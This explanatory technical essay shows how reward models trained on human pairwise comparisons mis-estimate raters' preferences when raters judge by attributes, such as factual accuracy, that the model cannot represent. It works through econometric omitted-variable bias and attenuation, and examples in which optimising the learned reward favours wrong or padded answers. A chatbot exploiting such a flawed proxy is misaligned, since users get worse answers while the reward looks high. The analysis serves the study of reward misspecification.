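# Learning human rewards when raters judge by attributes the reward model cannot represent

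## What raters see and what a reward model sees

A reward model is a statistical model that scores the behaviour of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's movement, by how much people would like it. Developers fit it to human judgements. In the most common setup, raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, the reward model learns scores that reproduce their picks, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. One problem is that raters often judge by something the reward model cannot represent. Economists face the same problem when they estimate demand, because a car buyer notices how well a car is built, while the researcher studying the purchase has only a table of prices and specifications.

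A user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened. Answer A gives 1869 in a single 20-word sentence. Answer B runs to 120 words, with pleasant background on Ferdinand de Lesseps and the sea route to India, but gives 1859, the year digging began. The rater looks the date up and picks A. The reward model (the learner, from here on) has access only to features of the text, and to keep the example small, length is the only feature. This is a realistic choice, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that answer length systematically confounds human preference judgements and that RLHF amplifies a slight length skew already in the data.

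### The rater's utility

Write the value that the rater places on an answer as

u = βx + γz + ε

Here x is the represented attribute, a property that the learner's features can express. In this example, it is length in hundreds of words. The weight β is how much one more unit of x adds to the rater's utility. The omitted attribute z is a property that the rater perceives and cares about but the learner's features cannot express. Here it equals 1 if the date is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its weight is γ. Both x and z can stand for lists of attributes, each with its own weight. The last term, ε, is noise, such as a lapse of attention or a turn of phrase that happened to please the rater. If β is 0.5 and γ is 2, then before noise A is worth 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 to the rater and B is worth 0.6.

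This is a random utility model, in which people choose the option with the highest utility, part of which looks random to the analyst. Daniel McFadden formalised such models for economics in 1974, as *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) recounts. An econometrics text, *Static Discrete Choice Models*, defines the error term as unobserved by the econometrician but observed by the person choosing. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who modelled comparisons in the 1920s, instead thought that people perceive the strength of each option with some error and pick whichever seems stronger at that moment. Under this reading, the noise allows a person to answer differently when shown the same pair again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also attributes this property to the noise.

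The two readings differ for the Suez answers. If the rater saw the pair a hundred times, her attention would wander some of those times, but 1859 would be the wrong date every time. Accuracy is therefore not noise to her, but a learner without z has to treat γz as noise along with ε.

### From utilities to the reward-model loss

Let v = βx + γz be the part of utility that is not noise, and let d = v(A) − v(B). The rater picks A when ε(B) is smaller than ε(A) + d. The probability of this depends on how the noise is distributed. The standard assumption is that the ε for each answer is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

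1. Hold ε(A) fixed at t. The probability that ε(B) falls below t + d is exp(−exp(−(t + d))).
2. Average this over all values of t, weighting each by the Gumbel density exp(−t) · exp(−exp(−t)).
3. Substitute s = exp(−t). The average becomes the integral of exp(−s(1 + exp(−d))) over s from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

So

P(A preferred to B) = σ(v(A) − v(B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

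This is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in utility. With d = 1.5, the rater picks the correct answer about 82% of the time.

Ernst Zermelo used the Bradley-Terry formula for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). The paper collects more than a dozen derivations, one of which gives a reason for the Gumbel distribution. If a sensation is the maximum of many small stimuli, its distribution tends to an extreme-value form, commonly the Gumbel, which leads to the Bradley-Terry model. If the sensation is their average, its distribution tends to the normal, which leads to the rival Thurstone-Mosteller model. The two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

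Training a reward model now turns out to be a familiar piece of econometrics. The learner assigns each answer a score r, and training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

over the recorded comparisons. If r were the rater's utility, σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) would be the probability of the pick she made. Multiply these probabilities over all comparisons, taken as independent, and the product is the likelihood of the data; take the logarithm, flip the sign and divide by the number of comparisons, and the result is the loss above. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies this as maximum likelihood for a binary logit, the economists' standard model of a choice between two options. When r is simply a weight times length, the reward model is a logistic regression of the pick on the difference in length, without an intercept. A large neural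 network replaces the weighted sum with a far more flexible function, but the likelihood is the same.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. For a fixed set of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical result that comparisons determine utilities up to one additive constant, provided that chains of wins link every item to every other in both directions.

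The scale of utility is also a convention. Multiplying every utility by three, noise included, leaves every choice the same, so the analyst has to pick a unit. The logit sets the unit by fixing the spread of the noise (the standard Gumbel has a variance of about 1.64). As described in SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, estimated weights therefore express the effect of an attribute relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. A weight of 0.5 per hundred words depends on how much the learner leaves unexplained as well as on the effect of length, which is why omitting z can shrink the weight on length even when accuracy and length are unrelated.

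### From the reward to the chatbot's behaviour

Developers rarely let a chatbot chase the learned reward without restraint. They maximise the average reward minus a penalty, λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the trained chatbot and a reference model, usually the same chatbot before this stage of training. The best policy under that objective has a closed form. For a prompt s and an answer y,

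π*(y|s) = π_ref(y|s) · exp(r(s, y)/λ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by an exponential in its reward. A small λ means a light penalty and a strong pull towards high scores.

Rawat applies the formula to a machine operator who can keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, keeping earns a reward of 1 and replacing earns −0.5, the reference policy keeps the engine with probability 0.6, and λ is 0.5. The exponential factors are 7.39 for keeping and 0.37 for replacing, and after rescaling, the new policy keeps the engine with probability 0.968. The formula can also be inverted to recover rewards from the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this inversion. In this example, it gives rewards of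 0.24 and −1.26, which are both 0.76 lower than the originals but still differ by 1.5.

For two answers to one prompt, Z(s) cancels, and the odds between them are the reference odds times exp(reward gap/λ). In the Suez Canal example, a learner whose weight on length is exactly right, at 0.5, scores B half a point above A. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and λ is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives the wrong date about 148 times as often as the right one. Training on the rater's own utility would have favoured the right date by more than three million to one. So a learner can have the correct weight on everything it represents and still produce the wrong behaviour, and a lighter penalty makes the wrong date even more likely.

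### Two kinds of omission, and their reverse

An attribute that affects raters' judgements may be missing from the reward model's input. Suppose a user asks whether the pharmacy on the corner is open now, and the chatbot replies that it is open until eight. The reply is true for a rater who judges it at noon on a Tuesday and false for one who judges it late on a Sunday. A reward model that takes only the text as input must give the reply the same score both times, whatever the model's architecture or size. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the raters' judgements but is not an input to the reward model. Their examples include the date of the comparison and the identity of the rater.

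*BA-DPO* (2026) proves a version of this for raters with personal biases. It splits each rater's bias into a shared part and a personal deviation. The shared part depends only on the prompt and the answer, so a policy can learn it. The deviation also depends on who did the rating, which is not an input to the policy, so no policy can represent it unless all raters have the same bias.

The other possibility is that the input contains the information but the features discard it, as with the Suez date. The characters "1859" are in the text, and a network that read the whole answer and had stored the history of the canal could mark the answer down for them, but a model given only the word count could not. Better features would fix this kind of omission, although the embeddings that a modern reward model learns can also discard information.

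A simulation by Rawat shows that extra data does little to make up for a missing feature. A simulated worker cares about wages and about amenities such as commute, flexibility and job security, and the data are comparisons between pairs of career histories. One learner treated every job as having average amenities. It reached 91% of the best attainable value and stayed there as the number of comparisons grew to 5,000. A neural network that received both attributes climbed to 99.9% as the data grew by the same amount. A learner that was given the correct formula and had to estimate only one number reached that level with 25 comparisons. Although the first learner achieved 91% of the best value, its decisions in a single run with 5,000 comparisons matched the optimal ones in only half of the possible situations. The jobs it accepted paid nearly as much as the optimal ones (an average of 70,000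 against 71,000) but scored 3.0 on amenities instead of 4.8.

In both kinds of omission, the rater knows something the learner does not. Much of the work on supervising capable AI systems deals with the reverse case, in which the rater sees or understands less than the AI does. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a 2017 experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People watching on video sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand around it, and rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré also write the value of behaviour as a weighted sum of features, but the feedback in their model depends on the features the rater believes to be present, and their remedy is to model those beliefs. In the Suez example, the reverse case would be a rater who never looked up the date, so her picks would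 carry no information about the truth. The picks of a rater who did look it up carry that information, but the learner cannot represent it.

### Bias and identification

Statistical bias is the gap between the true value of a quantity and the value that an estimation method gives on average. Unlike sampling error, the bias at issue here does not shrink as data accumulate, and the learner settles more firmly on a wrong value. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how Bradley-Terry training can produce this bias: if a large share of the better answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may give more weight to detail and politeness on all prompts, including those where neither matters. In the same way, if long answers are usually the accurate ones, the model gives length some of the weight that belongs to accuracy.

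A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would fix its value, whatever the estimation method. Comparisons do not identify the level of a reward, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but they do identify differences in reward if Bradley-Terry holds. An omitted attribute can leave more than the level unidentified. Suppose every detailed answer in a dataset is correct and every terse one is wrong. Raters who give detail a weight of 2 and ignore truth would make the same picks as raters who give truth a weight of 2 and ignore detail. No number of such comparisons could distinguish the two groups, but they would judge a detailed answer with a wrong date very differently, and a chatbot trained to be detailed may well produce one. Comparisons in which detail varied for reasons unrelated to accuracy would distinguish them. Economists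 call a source of such variation an instrument. This kind of ambiguity can also have other causes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that, without further restrictions, a continuum of combinations of raters' rewards, attention and default choices can fit the same data.

What, then, can a learner that lacks z infer about β from human judgements, and what can it infer about the best behaviour?

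## An omitted attribute unrelated to the represented ones

The mildest kind of omission is an attribute unrelated to those the learner represents. Suppose long answers are as accurate on average as short ones, and raters prefer shorter answers, all else equal. Accuracy is a matter of degree here, such as the share of an answer's claims that are true, in suitable units. Raters' weight on length is β = −0.5 per hundred words, and their weight on accuracy is γ = 2. The differences in length and accuracy between answers A and B, Δx and Δz, are uncorrelated across the dataset, and each is normally distributed with variance 1. The noise in each comparison, e, is standard normal.

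### Why the weight shrinks

If raters reported a number for how much more they liked A than B, the learner could run a linear regression of those numbers on Δx. Leaving out accuracy would not bias the estimated weight on length, which would still average −0.5. The extra scatter around the line would make the estimate less precise, but five times as many comparisons would restore the lost precision.

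In choice models, omitting an unrelated attribute is not generally harmless. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, reviews several economists' attempts to find conditions under which it would be. One conceded that his assumption was too restrictive to apply generally, and another called his own condition "of no practical use".

A pick shows only the sign of a utility difference, so choice models fix the spread of the noise by convention. The omitted attribute becomes part of that noise. If the noise is normal, as in the probit model, we can calculate the omitted attribute's effect on the weight exactly.

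1. The rater picks A when βΔx + γΔz + e is above zero.
2. The learner has only Δx, so what looks like noise to it is γΔz + e. This sum is normal, with mean zero and variance 1 + γ²var(Δz).
3. The probability of picking A at a given Δx is therefore Φ(βΔx / √(1 + γ²var(Δz))), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

A probit learner assumes noise with variance 1, so the weight it estimates is

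β / √(1 + γ²var(Δz))

In the example, the apparent noise has a variance of 5, so the estimate is −0.5/√5, or about −0.22. This shrinking towards zero is called attenuation. According to Cramer, Yatchew and Griliches (1985) gave the first straightforward derivation in *Specification Error in Probit Models*.

Randomisation doesn't prevent this bias. In a randomised trial, chance makes treatment unrelated to every patient characteristic, yet *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) shows that omitting a characteristic that affects the outcome still biases the estimated treatment effect. Similarly, a developer who added filler to randomly chosen answers would make length unrelated to accuracy but would not recover the −0.5.

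Whether an omitted attribute is "unrelated" can also depend on how we describe it. The utility −0.5Δx + 2Δz can be rewritten as −2.5Δx + 2w, where w = Δz + Δx, but w is correlated with length and Δz is not. *Removing Specification Errors from the Usual Formulation of Binary Choice Models* (2016) discusses an older argument that this ambiguity makes it meaningless to assume independence from "the" omitted variables. That argument seems too strong for a named attribute such as accuracy, because whether accuracy is correlated with length has a definite answer, but it is fair for the unnamed sum of everything a learner leaves out.

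### What survives in the choice probabilities

When A is a hundred words longer than B, the learner predicts that raters will pick A with probability Φ(−0.22), or 41%. This is correct as an average over all such pairs, but among pairs that tie on accuracy, raters pick the longer answer only 31% of the time. The average is closer to 50% because it includes pairs in which one answer is far more accurate than the other, and length hardly affects those choices. Wooldridge proves the general result for probit in a set of lecture slides, *Binary Response Models*: the data do not identify the effect of x at a particular value of the omitted variable, but they do identify its effect averaged over that variable, which the attenuated weight gives correctly.

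The proof relies on normal distributions. In 2005, Cramer ran simulations to test whether the result also holds for the logit (the Bradley-Terry case). *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer 2007, circulated earlier as Cramer 2006) extends them. Each simulated sample had 3,000 choices. Utility was the sum of two unrelated variables, each with a true weight of 1, and logistic noise. All three had a variance of 3.29, so each contributed a third of the total variation. Cramer fitted one logit with both variables and another with only the first, and repeated this 100 times for each of six distributions of the omitted variable. The formula predicts that the weight on the remaining variable will fall to about 0.70. The average effect is the mean change in choice probability per unit of the remaining variable.

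| Distribution of the omitted variable | Weight, both variables | Weight, one omitted | Average effect, both variables | Average effect, one omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.000 | 0.664 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Logistic | 1.001 | 0.680 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| t with 6 degrees of freedom | 1.006 | 0.687 | 0.132 | 0.131 |
| Lognormal | 1.005 | 0.695 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Two values, split 50/50 | 1.002 | 0.606 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
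| Two values, split 20/80 | 0.997 | 0.677 | 0.130 | 0.130 |

The weights fall by about a third while the average effects barely move. The smaller weight pulls the predicted probabilities towards one half, where a given change in utility affects choices most, which offsets the smaller weight. In one sample, the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities dropped from 0.35 to 0.17. The weights also fall slightly more than the formula predicts, because the combined noise no longer has a logistic distribution. The extra loss is at most 5%, except for the evenly split two-valued variable, where it is 13%. That exception matters for reward models because many omitted attributes have two values, such as right or wrong.

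These results are for choices between two options. According to *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), when people choose among several options, leaving out a variable shifts probability among them in complicated ways, and average effects are less stable. Cramer's result is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a learner trained on raters' favourites out of four or eight answers.

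### What the smaller scale does to the policy

Wooldridge asks whether attenuation is a problem and answers "Not really", because attenuation preserves the directions and relative sizes of the effects. This is a good answer for an economist who wants to predict choices, and it is partly reassuring for reward learning. If the learner represents length and politeness, and accuracy is unrelated to both, the two weights shrink by the same factor. The learner therefore still ranks answers as the raters would if the answers were equally accurate.

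But a developer also uses the size of the reward, which enters the trained policy's odds through exp(reward gap/λ). Suppose λ is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to give two equally accurate answers, one of them a hundred words shorter. With the raters' own weight of −0.5, training would favour the shorter answer by 148 to 1. With the attenuated weight, the odds would be about 9 to 1. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.22 while keeping the full weight would produce the same policy.

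In this example, the attenuated reward moves the chatbot too little even on length, which the learner does represent, so the weaker push is not suitable caution about the missing attribute. If accuracy and length are also independent in the reference model's answers, the best policy for the raters multiplies the probability of each answer by one factor for its length and another for its accuracy. The accuracy factor has the same average at every length, so the best policy favours shorter answers by the full 148 to 1.

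A uniform loss of scale is easy to repair. Developers can tune λ by looking at how far the policy moves, or they can divide all rewards by their standard deviation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this division is equivalent to changing the strength of the penalty. After it, weights of −0.22 and −0.5 lead to the same policy.

The loss is often not uniform. Suppose raters mind length equally on all prompts, but half the prompts are factual questions, on which accuracy varies as before, and half are requests to reword a paragraph, on which every answer is equally accurate. A learner flexible enough to fit each kind of prompt separately would find a weight on length of −0.22 for the questions and −0.5 for the rewording, and the trained chatbot would shorten its reworded paragraphs far more than its factual answers. The picks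 alone can't correct this. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a Bradley-Terry model whose noise has a different scale for each prompt, and points out that the picks then determine only the ratio of the reward gap to that scale.

Some training methods rescale rewards separately for each prompt. GRPO, a widely used one, samples a group of answers to a prompt and standardises their rewards within the group. This removes the difference between the factual questions and the rewording, but it also removes real differences. A prompt whose answers are all about equally good ends up with the same spread of rewards as one whose answers range from excellent to useless.

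Scale also affects the speed of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the reward by a given amount. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over the initial policy's answers. Attenuation by √5 divides that variance by 5, which raises the bound by a factor of about 1.7. In one experiment, they compressed the values of a reward that served as the ground truth without changing the ranking. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly under this perfectly accurate reward, whose variance was 0.11, than under less accurate reward models with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. They had put all the rewards on a common scale, so the slowdown came from poor separation between likely answers, not from the choice of units. A reward attenuated on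 only some prompts could cause the same slowdown even after a developer had normalised it across the whole dataset.

Comparisons between datasets have the same problem. If the weight on length is −0.22 in one dataset and −0.5 in another, that isn't evidence that the raters have different tastes, because the datasets may omit different amounts of what the raters judge by. A change from −0.22 to −0.5 after a developer gives the learner an accuracy feature isn't evidence that the raters' tastes changed, either.

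### A different curve

Probit keeps its form when the omitted attribute is normal, because the sum of two normal variables is normal. Logit does not keep its form even when the omitted attribute is logistic, because, as Cramer notes, the sum of two logistic variables is not logistic. A Bradley-Terry learner that omits an attribute therefore usually fits the wrong curve as well as the wrong scale.

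Suppose that every comparison is between a right answer and a wrong one, and that each answer is equally likely to be the right one, whatever its length. Being right is worth 4 to the rater, each step down in length from long to medium to short is worth 2, and the noise is logistic. The probability that the rater picks a short answer over a medium one is then the average of σ(2 + 4) and σ(2 − 4), which is 56%. The same holds for medium over long. For short over long, the probability is the average of σ(4 + 4) and σ(4 − 4), or 75%. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds for short over long must be the product of the odds for the two smaller steps, which gives only 62%, so no assignment of scores to the three lengths fits all three probabilities.

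Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in such a case, a learner with unlimited data finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, where closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected. If every pair in the example differed by a single step in length, the learner would estimate 0.12 for each unit of utility that length really contributes. If every pair compared a short answer with a long one, it would estimate 0.27.

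Cramer's simulations suggest that the curve matters little in ordinary cases, but an omitted attribute that is worth 4 and never ties is an extreme case. Cramer also judged the logit by average effects on choices, and a distorted curve can do more harm when a developer exponentiates the reward.

### Leaving the link free

The function that turns a utility difference into a choice probability is called the link, and in Bradley-Terry it is σ. One remedy is to estimate the link from the data. Nathan Kallus applied this idea to language models in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (December 2025), drawing on work that economists began in the 1970s and 1980s. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) applies it to comparisons between players, alternating between estimating the players' strengths and estimating the link, which can be any increasing function.

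Kallus starts from the same inversion as DPO, in which the reward gap between two answers equals λ times the gap in log(π/π_ref), the logarithm of how much more often the trained policy gives an answer than the reference model does. DPO applies σ to this gap and adjusts the policy until the resulting probabilities fit the picks. Kallus replaces σ with an unknown rising function Ψ. The probability of a pick then depends on the two answers only through the gap, or "index", so economists call this a single-index model. Ψ can absorb any rescaling of the reward, so the developer sets the scale by choosing how far the policy may move from the reference model on average, then adjusting the policy after training to meet that limit. Uniform attenuation therefore has no effect on the target policy.

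This requires the noise to have the same distribution for every comparison, whatever the prompt and answers. The best policy must be among those the learner can express, and the comparisons must cover the answers that the reference model gives, which they do if both answers in each pair come from it. The picks must also determine the index up to scale. They do so even if the link is not fixed in advance, provided that each prompt has at least three possible answers and the comparisons are sufficiently varied. The gap in the index between answers 1 and 3 must equal the sum of the gaps between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. A nonlinear change to the index would break such sums, so changing the link could not compensate for it across all the comparisons.

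Kallus gives three ways to fit the model:

- **Profiling** finds the best-fitting rising link for each candidate policy. It converges to the right policy, but Kallus proves no rate.
- **Orthogonalising** estimates the link by a smooth regression of the picks on the index. Mistakes in the estimated link affect the policy only through second-order terms, so they do little harm.
- **Ranking** needs no link at all. It compares pairs with pairs, and looks for an index that is higher where raters picked the first answer than where they picked the second.

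For simple classes of policy, the error of the last two methods falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. For richer classes, the error of ranking can fall much more slowly. In one case that Kallus works out, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as much data with orthogonalising and about 4,000 times as much with ranking.

The experiments simulate picks from a link that is an equal mixture of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. Omitting a right-or-wrong attribute produces exactly this link, as in the example with the three lengths, although Kallus presents it only as a generic departure from the logistic. In a small synthetic problem with 1,000 comparisons and ten possible answers, all methods did well without a shift. As the shift grew, DPO got steadily worse. Ranking also deteriorated, because the practical version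 replaces the exact ranking objective with a logistic approximation. Orthogonalising gave the best results throughout, while profiling held steady at a lower level.

Kallus then trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on simulated preferences for 5,000 prompts. DPO again fell behind as the shift grew, but here the ranking method was the most stable of the three. The experiment is small, with four repetitions, and Kallus advises reading it qualitatively. It also does not test how far real raters depart from the logistic curve, because a reward model supplied the preferences.

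The requirement of identical noise is the hardest to meet in practice. It fails for the mixture of factual questions and rewording requests, because the omitted accuracy adds noise to one and not the other. It also fails if the omitted attribute varies more among some responses than others. Economists have a fallback, the maximum score estimator, which Charles Manski introduced in 1975 and which requires only that the noise have a median of zero in every comparison. It chooses the weights that make the higher-scoring option match people's choice as often as possible. It works for a weighted sum of attributes, but it uses only the sign of each score gap, and Kallus doubts that it could identify the best policy for anything much more flexible. Neither method helps if long answers tend to be the accurate ones, because the noise then favours the longer answer.

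## An omitted attribute that moves with a represented one

Suppose now that long answers tend to be more accurate, so that Δx and Δz have a correlation, ρ, of 0.5. Everything else stays the same, including the raters' weights of −0.5 on length and 2 on accuracy. Economists call it endogeneity when a represented attribute is correlated with something the model leaves out.

### How the weight changes sign

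1. Split the difference in accuracy into a part that length predicts and a remainder: Δz = ρΔx + w. The remainder w is unrelated to Δx and has variance 1 − ρ².
2. Substitute this into the rater's utility difference, βΔx + γΔz + e. It becomes (β + γρ)Δx + γw + e.
3. As before, a probit learner treats whatever it cannot represent as noise with variance 1. Here that is γw + e, whose variance is really 1 + γ²(1 − ρ²), so the weight it estimates is

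(β + γρ) / √(1 + γ²(1 − ρ²))

In the example, the numerator is −0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the denominator is √4 = 2, so the estimate is 0.25. Because the estimate is positive, the learner concludes that raters like length, although they dislike it.

The numerator is the omitted-variable formula for linear regression, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) ranks among the most insightful in statistics. If raters reported how much more they liked A than B, a regression of those numbers on length would give 0.5, which also has the wrong sign. The denominator is the attenuation from before, slightly weaker because length now carries some of the information about accuracy. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

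| Correlation of length and accuracy | Estimated weight on length (true weight −0.5) |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 0 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 |

At a correlation of 0.25, the raters would seem not to care about length. A negative correlation would make their dislike of it look stronger than it is.

For the logit, *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* derives a close approximation that multiplies γ²(1 − ρ²) by about 0.35. A Bradley-Terry learner would therefore estimate a weight of about 0.35 if the raters' noise were logistic. The paper checks the denominator by simulation. In one case, the omitted covariate had the same weight and correlation as accuracy has here, and a treatment effect of 0.5 shrank to 0.347, compared with the predicted 0.350. With skewed or heavy-tailed covariates, the effect shrank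 to between 0.35 and 0.40.

This bias is likely to occur with mathematics answers. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Bradley-Terry reward models struggle to learn whether an answer is correct, which takes symbolic checking, and rely on how detailed the solution is.

### Two worlds with the same comparisons

We will call the world described so far the hidden-accuracy world. In a second, length-only world, raters like length with a weight of 0.25, care about nothing else, and have standard normal noise. In both worlds, raters pick A with probability Φ(0.25Δx) for every Δx. If A is a hundred words longer than B, they pick it 60% of the time.

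Any dataset of lengths and picks is therefore equally likely in the two worlds. More comparisons would bring the estimate closer to 0.25 in both. A larger network could fit a more complicated function of length, but Φ(0.25Δx) is already the correct one. Testing the learner on held-out comparisons wouldn't distinguish the worlds either, because the best prediction from length alone is that raters will pick the longer answer, and this is right 58% of the time in both.

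A developer can't tell from such a low score alone whether the learner is missing an attribute. In the hidden-accuracy world, a learner that also represented accuracy would predict 84% of the picks. But in the length-only world, raters are erratic, and no learner could do better than 58%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that even high accuracy on held-out preferences doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training.

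Showing each pair to several raters would help a little. Raters in the hidden-accuracy world would agree with each other more often than raters in the length-only world, because an answer's accuracy is the same for every rater. Their agreement would show that the learner lacks some stable attribute, but it would not determine the weight on length. For example, raters might like length with a weight of 0.5 and also care about wit, which is unrelated to length. If wit contributes a variance of 3 to their utility differences, they make the same picks as the raters who dislike length, and agree with each other just as often.

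Ratings of single answers have a similar limit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot identify both the mean and the spread of a normally distributed reward, but that both can be identified if raters also judge each answer against two fixed standards. This addresses the problem of scale, but in the hidden-accuracy world the mean reward at each length would still include the accuracy that usually comes with that length, so it would still rise with length.

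Let m(Δx) be the average difference in accuracy among pairs whose lengths differ by Δx. The picks depend on β only through the sum βΔx + γm(Δx), so any value of β fits if m is free to make up the rest. With γ = 2, a weight of +3 on length fits the data if accuracy falls by 1.25 units per hundred words, and a weight of −3 fits if accuracy rises by 1.75. Without some knowledge of how accuracy varies with length, we cannot infer even the sign of β from the comparisons. To guarantee identification, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) therefore assumes, among other things, that there are no unobserved confounders, which we cannot confirm from the comparisons alone.

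Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether a wrong model of human behaviour does any harm. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do. The test assumes unlimited data and checks whether the learned reward ranks all policies as the true reward does. It does if the modelling error has the same effect as a harmless change to the true reward, such as multiplying it by a positive constant. Attenuation multiplies β by a positive constant, so it passes this test as far as length is concerned. In the example, the correlated omission replaces β with (β + 1)/2, which makes any weight between −1 and 0 positive.

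### When the wrong weight still helps

A learner that gets the sign of β wrong can still rank answers usefully. In the hidden-accuracy world, raters value an answer 0.5 more on average when it is a hundred words longer, because the extra accuracy outweighs the tedium. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the longest will therefore please the raters, as long as length and accuracy stay related as before.

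Length and accuracy can stay related even during training. If the reward depends only on length, the best policy leaves the relative odds of two equally long answers as they were in the reference model. Training to this optimum would make long answers more common without changing the accuracy of answers of a given length. The effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on how length and accuracy are related in the reference model's answers.

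Suppose the lengths of its answers to a prompt are normally distributed with variance 0.5, so that the difference in length between two answers has variance 1, and λ is 0.1. Training on the learned weight of 0.25 lengthens the average answer by 125 words. If accuracy rises with length in this model's answers as much as it does in the dataset, raters gain 0.625 units of utility. If its longer answers are no more accurate than its short ones, raters lose 0.625 units. The loss could easily happen when the comparisons came from several models, because a strong, wordy model and a weak, terse one would together produce a correlation between length and accuracy that neither has by itself.

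Real training only approximates the best policy, and padding is an easy way to make an answer longer. A hundred words of padding raise the learned reward by 0.25 and lower the raters' utility by 0.5. If the reference model is equally likely to give the padded and the plain version, optimising the learned reward favours the padded one by 12 to 1, although optimising the raters' utility would strongly favour the plain one.

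### Good predictions and wrong explanations

Steinhardt makes the same point about machine learning in general in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. Training makes a model good at predicting quantities that appear in the data. A person's utility function is a latent variable, which the model has to infer because it never appears in the data, and a model can predict well while inferring the utility function badly.

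Steinhardt's example is a model of which drinks people buy. Buyers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but nobody has recorded the temperature. The model might attribute the preference to a recorded variable that varies with temperature, as the learner attributes the value of accuracy to length. Its estimates of what buyers want might also become less certain, or the utilities it assigns to the drinks might move closer together, which is attenuation. The model can keep predicting well on similar data but fail when someone intervenes. His more serious case is the design of timber auctions, where predicting how bidders would behave under new rules requires knowing what the timber is worth to them.

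The two-worlds example is in one respect worse than the cases Steinhardt describes, because no check of the model's fit would expose the error. He calls a model well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of outcomes, and he considers maximising predictive accuracy generally safe for such models. The learner with a weight of 0.25 meets this definition, since its choice probabilities are exactly right. The error is to read 0.25 as the raters' own weight on length.

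Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many hypothetical situations, including interventions, but he concedes that it is unclear how to train for this when the data contain only what actually happened. Here, one intervention would be enough to tell the two worlds apart. If raters compared an answer with a copy padded by a hundred words, they would pick the padded copy 31% of the time in the hidden-accuracy world and 60% of the time in the length-only world.

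In a follow-up post, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right explanation would predict all of them, but a few errors in its details could bring its accuracy below 99%. They consider the objection that the right explanation would also predict how the person works, and so score better on finer measures. They think this is reasonable but not safe to rely on, because simple models of word sequences had long predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the model with the wrong explanation would predict that the person carries on with the boring task.

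They also give a case that limits Steinhardt's remedy. Bob would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment for the habit existed. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of hypothetical situations, yet he may be addicted and not value it at all. Raters who were always swayed by padding would pose the same problem, because no comparison would reveal that they'd choose differently on reflection.

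### Reward, attention and defaults

An attribute can be in plain view and still have little effect on a rater who doesn't look for it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, published in July 2026, models this by writing the log-odds of picking A over B as

η + a(R(A) − R(B))

R is the value a rater would give an answer after considering everything relevant. The multiplier a is zero or more and measures how much attention the rater gives the comparison. The default η covers habits such as choosing whichever answer comes first or has a familiar format. Both a and η can differ from pair to pair.

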